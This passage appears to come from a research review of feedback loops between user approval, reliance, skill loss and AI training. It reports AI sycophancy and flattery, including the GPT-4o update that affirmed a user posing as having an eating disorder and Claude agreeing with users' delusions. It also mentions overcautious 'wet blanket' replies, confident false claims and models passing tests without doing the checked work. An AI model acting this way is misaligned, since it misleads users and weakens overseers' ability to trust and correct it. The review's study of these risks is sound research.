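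Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that ratings from 1,000 people in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry as much information as those of about 48 independent people. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure, but not larger. All of these numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and ways to test it, but have no data from raters. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who may work under different conditions.

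There is little direct evidence that raters tire. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the first batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last ones, and the increase was clear for two of the three people. Agreement also fell most sharply in those last batches. One would expect this pattern from people labelling with little thought, but they were not comparing answers from AI models.

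Preferences are also unstable over a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. If the changes were random, they would add noise to the ratings without pushing the model in any particular direction.

Over longer periods, raters can become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. In the 14 pairs of unchanged models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, so new voters do not explain the whole rise. But people's preferences between the two models showed no trend in 2024, and RLHF mostly uses such preferences.

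These voters became harder to please, while the GitHub reviewers approved more of the agents' code as they gained experience. But stricter voters are not necessarily better at finding errors, and the votes do not show whether an answer was correct. Arena voters also have no deadline and nothing to gain from a quick approval. Still, their votes are evidence that people's standards for AI do not always slip as they get used to it.

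Reliance can affect ratings more directly when raters use AI help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with different kinds of help from a model. Those who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the examples the model got wrong. Seeing only search results, or a debate, neither helped nor hurt. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that one kind of AI help raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right but had no clear effect where it was wrong. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answer showed no such gap, so how raters use AI may matter as much as whether they use it.

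How well people correct an AI's errors also depends on the effort required and their attitude towards AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI, and were less likely to correct wrong ones when this took extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment, people with more negative attitudes towards AI were more accurate overall. They changed more labels that were already right, but left fewer wrong ones uncorrected.

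Raters who see the same wrong suggestion are likely to make the same mistake, so hiring more raters would not average these errors out. If the suggestions come from an earlier version of the model in training, its mistakes could pass into the ratings used to train its successor. However, these studies examined only the ratings, and no published experiment appears to have weakened people's judgement through AI use, trained a model on their ratings, and measured whether the new model's errors were harder to catch.

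## Has training on user approval misaligned deployed products?

Most of the experiments on training for approval used small models, simulated users or, in one case, faulty code. There is more realistic evidence from a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI published a short account of the problem on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

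### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating their hunger, and it wrote them.

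OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

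An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point below an honest one on the main signal, but 1.5 points above it on the thumbs signal. If thumbs carry 30% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 points lower overall, and training discourages it. It scores higher once thumbs carry more than 40% of the weight. Raising that weight by 8 percentage points, to 38%, would therefore do no harm, but a second increase of the same size would bring it to 46% and make training favour flattery.

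OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had presented such ratings as a normal part of training and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the longer account to mean that the company had never before added a reward based on thumbs ratings, and said that using them at all was risky.

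OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although nobody explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

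The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things. OpenAI used user approval as one signal in training the model and again in deciding to release it. A developer that stopped training on ratings could still favour agreeable models by releasing whichever candidate users like best.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the fault had become a big public story. The software developer Willison writes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that he heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it. OpenAI says it was watching internal signals as well as user feedback, so its accounts don't show how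 much longer the update would have lasted without the complaints.

The episode shows that the training link can operate in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that public complaint can help to break it within days. It is less clear why users liked the model in the test but complained about it in public. The two groups may have been different people. Users may also enjoy flattery in a single reply but find it irritating after a few days, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

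The fault in ChatGPT was unusually easy to notice because it changed the model's whole manner overnight. Users remembered how it had behaved the week before, and anyone could recognize a ridiculous compliment in a screenshot. Fewer people might have objected if the same change had arrived gradually over five updates. If a coding agent had instead started leaving out security checks more often, it would not have produced screenshots that anyone could judge so easily.

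The episode also illustrates only one link of the loop. Neither account suggests that dependence on ChatGPT had made users' ratings less reliable. People who had never relied on it might have rewarded the same flattery.

### What Claude's users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for less conspicuous harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Since researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, they measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would lead to one of these outcomes. For example, a model that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot creates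 severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality. A user who keeps asking what to text a partner, and sends the model's replies word for word, may be acting against their values.

Another Claude model rated each conversation for each kind of potential as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, where "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe".

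Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing with what the person already believed, and seldom by inventing something.

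These figures describe potential harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of an action the user regretted in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

To see what users approved of, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of potential, conversations where it was moderate or severe received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, and this pattern was consistent across subjects. However, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

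Users' ratings also depended on whether they seemed to recognise the harm. Conversations with signs that users regretted their actions or judgements had a much lower share of thumbs-up than average, while those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief had a higher share. Training on these ratings would therefore tend to discourage the harms that users notice and encourage the ones they don't.

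The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but remained below 10%. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any model or other single cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and different kinds of users may have chosen to leave ratings.

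The share could rise even if Claude handled personal conversations no differently. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 50 have disempowerment potential and 300 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the total falls to 800, and the same 50 make up 6.3% of rated conversations instead of 5%. The rise is also not evidence that training on ratings made Claude worse. Sharma and colleagues warn only that such ratings could create bad incentives if developers used them to train preference models (also called reward models).

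The researchers directly tested one of these preference models, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the one it scored highest. Giving the preference model more replies to choose from did not substantially change how often it picked a disempowering one.

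In terms of the amplification formula, the preference model's rewards had little overall correlation with disempowerment on these prompts, so selecting for high reward had little effect on it. This weakens the case for the loop, because the bias in users' ratings did not carry over to the preference model, which could shape training. But the preference model did not correct the behaviour either. The prompts were also unrepresentative, and the AI that classified the replies sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

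### Whether users want ever more agreement

If people always preferred the more agreeable of two models, companies competing for users would have a reason to keep making them more agreeable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. In each of ten tasks, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the side the person was leaning towards. The share was 77% for a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

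People rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a future task, though this difference could be due to chance. The effects are tiny, but they are evidence against the idea that users will reward any increase in sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues found that people were more inclined to return to a model that took their side than to one that criticised them. Both results could be right if people like a moderate amount of agreement and current models already provide it. Training on user approval would then make a critical model more agreeable, but the effect would weaken as sycophancy rose and stop once the model was agreeable enough, so the feedback loop would stabilise.

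The ordinary chatbot's sycophancy also did not entrench people's first inclinations. Among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who had talked to the chatbot made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The more sycophantic version produced almost no convergence. Agreement did influence people, but the information in the ordinary chatbot's replies seems to have outweighed it.

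These decisions were mostly impersonal, and the chatbot usually replied in about two sentences. The severe cases in Claude's data often ran to dozens of exchanges about a relationship or a supposed conspiracy. Someone in such a conversation may want more agreement than a person deciding how to invest an experimenter's money.

### How much current models learn from ratings

User ratings are now only one of several influences on a model. Developers also write documents, called specifications, that describe how a model should behave, and use other models to generate or judge training examples based on them. For mathematics and code, they can automatically reward a model when its answer is correct or its program passes tests. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that training had moved well beyond human feedback alone, but that such feedback "continues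 to play a central role".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, describes the later stages of training as aimed at the values in Anthropic's specification, which it calls Claude's constitution. According to the card, Anthropic also pays crowd workers for "preference selection", which presumably means choosing between replies. Its description of the training process does not mention ratings from Claude's users. Training on hired workers' choices is less likely to teach a model to tailor flattery to its users than training on those users' ratings.

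OpenAI's 2025 account describes a mixture of signals, including whether users like the answers. After the withdrawal, OpenAI did not promise to stop using ratings, but said it would revise how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. Weighting long-term satisfaction would help with flattery that people tire of. It would do less for the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs, because most of them expressed continued belief instead of regret.

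None of these documents gives the weight of each signal, so outsiders cannot calculate how strongly approval shapes a current model. Its influence probably also varies by subject, because an automatic test can check whether a program runs but not whether someone should leave their partner. As developers rely more on checkable rewards for technical work, human preferences may most affect how models handle conversations about personal life, where disempowerment potential was highest.

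Coding products such as Cursor's are a partial exception, because users' responses also help to train their models. Automatic tests don't remove the problem either, since a model can learn to pass them without doing what they were meant to check.

### Sycophancy from one generation to the next

If flattery were strengthening the loop unchecked, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, but on average this tendency has shown no significant trend since 2024, with an estimated change of −0.24 percentage points a year. They measured only each model's first reply, and used a different AI to rate models added after April 2026, which could hide a small change.

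Sycophancy has risen in some new model generations and fallen in others. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini models an average sycophancy score of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The increase from 2.0 to 2.5 was small but statistically clear. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though it gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

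Current models can still be very sycophantic in longer conversations. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 conversations. With ordinary instructions, they were often sycophantic and rarely too cold. Telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight but significantly increased coldness in seven. Developers can therefore partly choose how sycophantic a model is, but reducing sycophancy risks making the model worse at supporting people who need support.

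Some older tests no longer detect the problem. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), current models scored at or near 0% on established tests of sycophancy, such as whether a model goes along with a false premise. But a model with ordinary instructions accepted the writer's framing in half the cases when tested on ten posts by people whom others had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. Ten posts are far too few for a reliable rate, though the contrast suggests that developers have largely removed the simple sycophancy that well-known tests measure, while a social kind remains.

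More than two years of new models have produced no lasting rise in sycophancy, which weakens the case for a runaway loop of flattery. The pressure from user approval could still be strong, because users may already have as much agreement as they want, or developers may be removing sycophancy about as fast as training adds it. If developers are holding it down, it could rise once they stop measuring it or find that reducing it drives users away.

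Sycophancy scores are also a poor measure of mistakes that people approve because they cannot see them. A model can politely disagree with its user and still write code with a security hole. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The model also makes false factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. Training on approval could encourage confident errors like these, but so could an automatic reward that credits right answers and doesn't penalize wrong guesses. To separate these possible causes, a developer could train copies of a model with and without human ratings, then count the confident errors that reviewers accept from each.

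## When do reliance and skill loss reinforce each other?

Reliance and skill loss could reinforce each other even if developers never trained models on human approval. A person who gives more work to an AI practises less, so their own work gets worse relative to the AI's, which gives them a reason to hand over even more. No study has tracked people through this cycle for months, so the argument that it can trap them rests mainly on mathematical models. These models are most useful for identifying the conditions such a trap requires.

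### Skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi model one person doing a long series of similar tasks. The person has skill θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and delegates a share p of the tasks to an AI with fixed skill θₐ. Work done at skill θ has an average error of (1 − θ)², so a skill of 0.4 gives an error of 0.36 and a skill of 0.5 gives 0.25. An outside judge, such as a teacher, grades all the work accurately.

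Skill changes at the rate

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ].

The first term in the square brackets is learning. People practise on the tasks they keep, 1 − p, and learn more when they have more left to learn, 1 − θ. The second term is forgetting, which has strength Δ and grows with delegation and with the skill people have to lose. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and makes learning slow for someone who knows almost nothing.

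Delegation changes at the rate

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

The term in square brackets compares the person's average error with the AI's. Delegation rises when the AI does better and falls when the person does, and κ sets how fast it changes.

If the share of delegated tasks, p, stays constant, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ = 2, someone who delegates 30% of tasks ends up at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6) = 0.54, whatever their skill at the start. Lost practice lowers their skill but doesn't make it collapse.

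When delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes instead of one. The person ends up either with full skill and no delegation, or with no skill and full delegation. Between these lies a third equilibrium, called a saddle point, at

θ = θₐ and p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − (1 − Δ)θₐ).

At the saddle point, the person is as good as the AI, so they have no reason to delegate more or less, and learning offsets forgetting. But this balance is unstable. A little more delegation lowers the person's skill, which makes the AI look better and raises delegation again. A boundary curve through the saddle point divides the possible starting combinations of skill and delegation. People who start above it, with more delegation, lose their skill, while people who start below it keep learning. The curve rises with skill, so experts can delegate more than beginners without losing their skill.

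A better AI lowers the boundary at every level of human skill. With Δ = 2, delegation at the saddle point is 0.33 when the AI's skill is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.8 and 0.05 when it is 0.9. A person whose skill is also 0.9 would therefore eventually lose all of it if they started out delegating more than about 5% of their tasks to the last of these AIs. The boundary is lower for anyone less skilled.

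### A skill that disappears behind steady results

In one of Huang and Vishnoi's examples, a person starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 (Δ = 2, κ = 3). Solving the equations numerically gives the path below, in arbitrary units of time. The last column shows the same person without AI.

| Time | Skill | Share delegated | Average error with AI | Average error without AI |
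|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

The AI helps at first, and the person's skill rises a little because they still do most of the tasks themselves. But they would have learned faster without the AI, and by time 1 they would already have been making smaller errors on their own. Their skill peaks shortly before time 2 and then falls towards zero.

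The person would have ended up highly skilled if they had started by delegating 20% of tasks instead of 30%. Even starting at 30%, their skill would have reached 0.54 and overtaken the AI's if delegation had stayed at that level. Their skill collapses because delegation grows, and each drop in skill makes it grow faster.

The average error with AI stays between 0.29 and 0.33 while skill falls by almost half. A manager who looked only at the quality of the work would not notice the decline. The person wouldn't either, because on every task the AI is better than they are at that moment. Only a comparison with someone who never used the AI would reveal the loss. A more capable AI also makes the early advantage last longer, since an unassisted person needs more time to catch up.

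### What the result depends on

The long-run loss in performance depends on assuming, generously, that practice eventually makes anyone perfect while the AI stays at 0.5. If the AI were better than any person could become, full delegation would produce better work, and losing the skill would matter mainly if someone needed it for another purpose, such as checking the AI. In the model, a person either does a task or hands it over, and Huang and Vishnoi leave review and verification to future work.

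The outcomes are all-or-nothing because, in the delegation equation, delegation keeps rising towards 100% if the AI stays ahead by any margin. A real programmer, by contrast, can give an agent the routine code and keep the design work. In one variant of the model, the AI's skill differs from task to task, but the person delegates without considering which tasks it does well, so the differences average out. Someone who chose carefully which tasks to delegate would probably keep some skills and lose others.

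The person also needs accurate feedback on the AI's answers. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students could tell good advisers from bad ones only when they found out the right answers. Huang and Vishnoi show that overestimating an AI increases delegation just as improving the AI would, so more people end up without skill.

Two other variants make the result less severe. In the first, people learn from the AI's work with strength β, and their skill under full delegation settles at βθₐ/(β + Δ) instead of zero, which is half the AI's skill when learning from the AI is as strong as forgetting. In the second, the quality of the AI's work depends partly on the user's skill, as it may when a programmer has to tell an agent what a program should do. The AI's advantage then shrinks, and it disappears if quality depends entirely on the user's skill. The two outcomes still occur in simulations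 that add random noise to the comparison. Huang and Vishnoi do not calibrate the model to real people and present it as a guide to the kinds of behaviour that are possible.

### A threshold near 0.85

Park and colleagues attach a number to the danger. Their model is similar, with H for human skill, D for the share delegated and K for the AI's capability:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄.

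Here α is the speed of learning, β the speed of forgetting and γ the response to the AI's advantage. The small number ε lets people relearn from zero skill. The last term is social pressure, which grows with everyone else's average delegation, D̄. This model also has one stable outcome with full skill, another with none, and a saddle point between them.

Park and colleagues report a critical threshold when AI capability, K, is about 0.85. They simulated 100 people for 200 steps at each of 50 values of K. Average final skill was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90.

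In the equations, the skilled outcome remains stable until K reaches 1. The simulated people's skill collapses earlier, at 0.85, because random fluctuations push some of them across the boundary. They also all start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of tasks. The starting point matters in a model with two stable outcomes, so a different initial skill would probably move the threshold. Changing settings one at a time moved it between about 0.82 and 0.92, but that test did not include initial skill.

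To connect the model to real skill loss, Park and colleagues took one result from each of four fields and calculated

β = −ln(1 − decline)/time.

The Turkish students' 17% deficit after four sessions gives a β of 0.047 per session, and the endoscopists' 21% drop over 12 weeks gives 0.020 per week. The other two results concern airline pilots and people who navigate by GPS. For the GPS users, the researchers converted a correlation with memory into a decline of about 30%. Some value of β fits any decline over any period, so a match was guaranteed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such fits have "zero degrees of freedom". The students' 17% was also a gap between two groups who were learning, not a measure of forgetting. The simulations behind the threshold used a β of 0.03 per step rather than any of these estimates.

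The main test uses maths scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD average fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted the skill equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using internet use as a proxy for delegation, and accounted for 94.6% of the variation. Because they took delegation from data rather than from the model, the fit doesn't test the second equation or the threshold. A separate straight line for each country accounted for 98.1% of the variation. The skill equation does better only after a statistical penalty for complexity, because it has three parameters compared with 30 for the lines.

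The scores are also weak evidence about AI. They end in 2022, before chatbots were common in schools, and 17 of the 28 points lost came between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic disrupted teaching. The OECD reports that average maths scores have since fallen by another 9 points and reading by 14 across 35 member countries, while science did not change. Students can delegate science homework too, so a general loss of skill should have lowered all three. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that maths scores fell by 22 points in member countries between 2015 and 2025, but by only 8 elsewhere. Technology might explain some of that gap, but so might many other differences between school systems.

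To place real models on the K scale, Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four professional and academic tests by human experts' scores. The average ratio was 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1. But nothing links a ratio of exam scores to the capability that drives delegation in the simulation. A less favourable estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result also lowers its average to 0.83, which is below the threshold instead of above it. On the medical exam, GPT-4 already had a ratio of 1.00 in 2023, and at K = 1 the equations no longer have a stable outcome in which people keep their skill. Taken literally, this would mean that doctors with access to GPT-4 were bound to lose their skill. Park and colleagues call the ratios upper bounds and the threshold a hypothesis.

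They also describe dependency as practically irreversible, estimating that people who had lost all their skill would need about 2,000 time units without AI to regain half of it. That estimate seems to assume that learning stays almost as slow as it is at zero skill, but in their equation it speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation with their settings (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01) gives about 92 time units, less than half the length of one simulation. Skill would stay lost while people kept delegating everything, but it would return fairly quickly if they stopped.

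### When colleagues stop checking

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates people who stop checking the AI's work, rather than people who stop doing the work themselves, as in the first two models. Each of 400 simulated people repeatedly chooses to solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify that answer, which takes extra effort. They choose based on how reliable they think the AI is. Verifying shows them whether the answer is correct, while accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker and more favorable impression of the AI. People can therefore remain too optimistic about the AI because they don't check it.

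Biswas then lets people see what their colleagues do. Accepting answers unchecked becomes more attractive as more colleagues do it, an effect called social proof. With a weak AI and hard tasks, this raised overreliance from about 0.30 to 0.51 and cut how often people chose to verify from 29% to 0.4%. The overreliance score counts 1 for each wrong answer accepted unchecked and 0.5 for each partly right one, averaged over all tasks. It includes errors that a sensible person might have accepted, so it is broader than overreliance in the strict sense.

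A simplified version shows when social proof can tip a group. Let u be the share who accept answers unchecked, s the strength of social proof, c the advantage of being careful, and k how decisively people pick the better option. In equilibrium,

u = 1/(1 + exp(−k(su − c))).

If one more person in a hundred stops checking, others see the change and at most ks/4 more in a hundred stop as a result. This maximum is the loop gain at the steepest point of the curve, and it exceeds 1 when ks is above 4. Tipping also requires c to be within a particular range, because if care is clearly worthwhile or clearly pointless, the group can settle at only one level of checking.

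Biswas normally set k to 10 and raised s as far as 0.6. At s = 0.6, the gain could reach 1.5, and the range for c runs from about 0.26 to 0.34, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. At c = 0.3, the group could settle with either 7% or 93% of people accepting answers unchecked, depending on where it started.

The full simulation showed no such lock-in. Groups ended up in the same place whether they started with high or low trust in the AI. This held at every strength of social proof, even when Biswas raised k to 30, which allows a gain of up to 4.5. Biswas attributes this to differences between people, random variation, and changes in the advantage of care as people learn, which together keep c out of the range that tipping requires and smooth the transition. Checking still nearly disappeared, but it would return if social proof weakened. Biswas expects checking in real workplaces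 to erode gradually too, which would be harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

Better AI has a mixed effect in this model. On hard tasks without social proof, overreliance was 0.28 with the weak AI and 0.12 with the strong one, because the strong one made fewer mistakes. But people using the strong AI fell further short of the best choice available to them, by 0.44 compared with 0.17 for the weak AI, and they almost never relied on their own judgement when it was better than the AI's.

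### None of the three retrains the AI

In all three models, reliance affects later reliance. In the first two it does so by changing the person's skill, and in the third by changing what people believe about the AI and see their colleagues do. All three leave out the training step. Huang and Vishnoi state that their feedback runs through human skill and reliance, not retraining. In one variant of their model, the AI improves on a fixed schedule regardless of what its users do, and this can move a person across the boundary from the safe side. Park and colleagues keep K constant, and Biswas keeps the AI's quality constant.

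These models therefore cover the links between reliance and weaker checking, and provide no evidence that weak checking makes the next AI worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe that step in words, but none of the equations include it.

Adding training on user approval to Huang and Vishnoi's model would require more than letting the AI's skill vary. In the model, an outside judge marks the work correctly, whereas approval comes from the user, whose ability to judge may be declining. The AI could then appear to improve simply because the user had become worse at spotting its errors. The model's variant with a misjudged AI is similar, but its misjudgement does not grow as the user's skill falls. The model would also need separate measures of the AI's real quality and of how convincing its errors are, since training on approval could make the errors more convincing without improving the quality.

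Some other models do retrain the AI, but not on people's approval of its answers. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, link human thinking, the quality of available data and the capability of models trained on that data. They report a critical level of reliance beyond which all three deteriorate. But they choose the level of reliance rather than letting the model determine it. At any fixed positive level, their equations are linear and have a single, stable equilibrium, so human skill and model capability decline smoothly as reliance rises, without a tipping point. In *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026), people and models also affect each other through a shared archive of text. In both systems, a model can get worse because its training data gets worse, even if nobody approves a wrong answer.

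Tipping points also depend on how people respond to good advice. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) find that an economy can lose its general knowledge if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily reduce their own effort in response. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) allows AI to strengthen human thinking as well as weaken it. Depending on the settings, the model produces gradual decline, the sudden loss of a stable state, or repeating cycles. The paper describes irreversible decline caused by AI as "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question". Because the possible outcomes vary so much, irreversible decline in one model is weak evidence that it is happening in reality.

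### Measurements that would test the models

Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate their model from data, but have so far tried the method only on synthetic data. Researchers would record what share of tasks each person delegates in each period, how well the AI does alone, and how well the person does alone on randomly chosen tasks. The tasks must be chosen randomly because people who choose their own may keep the ones they are best at and look more skilled than they are. Researchers could then use the changes between periods to estimate Δ and κ, and from those the position of the boundary.

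A stronger test would randomly give some people access to the AI later than others of equal skill, then follow both groups for months once they have the same access. If people lose only as much skill as their eventual level of delegation causes, the two groups should converge. If there is a boundary and earlier access pushes some people across it, the groups should drift further apart. Huang and Vishnoi accept that their explanation would be in doubt if early reliance made no difference to later skill, or if a better AI did not lower the threshold.

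Testing Park and colleagues' threshold requires measuring people's skill at several levels of AI capability, to see whether it drops suddenly or declines steadily. Taking the AI away afterwards would show how fast skill returns. An experiment to test Biswas's model could vary whether people see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, record how often they check answers themselves, and then hide the colleagues' behaviour again. If checking stayed low afterwards, the group would be locked into that habit after all.

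All of these studies should also include planted errors to measure checking directly. The models treat skill as the ability to do a task, or checking as a choice people make, and none of them includes a decline through disuse in people's ability to catch an AI's mistakes.

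## Can people and AI reinforce each other's false beliefs?

An AI trained on people's judgements can learn their mistakes and pass them on to other people, whose judgements may then train the next AI. Unlike the models of skill and delegation, this loop includes the AI's training. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a mistake through most of this loop in experiments with 1,401 people.

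### A small bias that an AI enlarged

In the main experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" slightly too often. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" much too often. Another 50 people then practised alone before working with the network. For each set they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their mind. In a parallel experiment, people who had studied the first group's answers took the network's place.

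| Share of sets judged "more sad" (correct share: 50%) | Through an AI | Through people |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| The network, or the people in its place | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| Last group, practising alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Last group, after contact began | 56.3% | 51.5% |

In the last block of trials with the network, the share of "more sad" answers reached 61.4%. People gave these answers before they saw the network's answer to the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it. They also changed their answer in 33% of cases when the network disagreed, compared with 11% when another person did. Part of the effect came from the AI's reputation. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, the share reached only 55.3% in the last block.

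The network enlarged the bias because it learned from noisy answers: people had judged only 63% of the sets correctly. When trained on the correct answers, the network was 96% accurate and almost unbiased. When trained on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. If nothing in the pictures predicts the answer, always choosing the more common one gives the right answer 53% of the time, and no other strategy does better. When the researchers put the same 3-point bias into otherwise correct answers, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

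This experiment is among the closest laboratory tests of a closed loop, because it measured the same bias at every stage. The bias was 3.1 points in the first group, 15.3 in the network and 6.3 in the last group. Taken at face value, the bias in people doubled in one pass through the loop, a loop gain of about 2. But Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the last group's answers, so they did not show that the bias would keep growing. The first group's bias also came mostly from its first 25 trials and shrank with practice, which would weaken the loop if experienced people supplied the training data.

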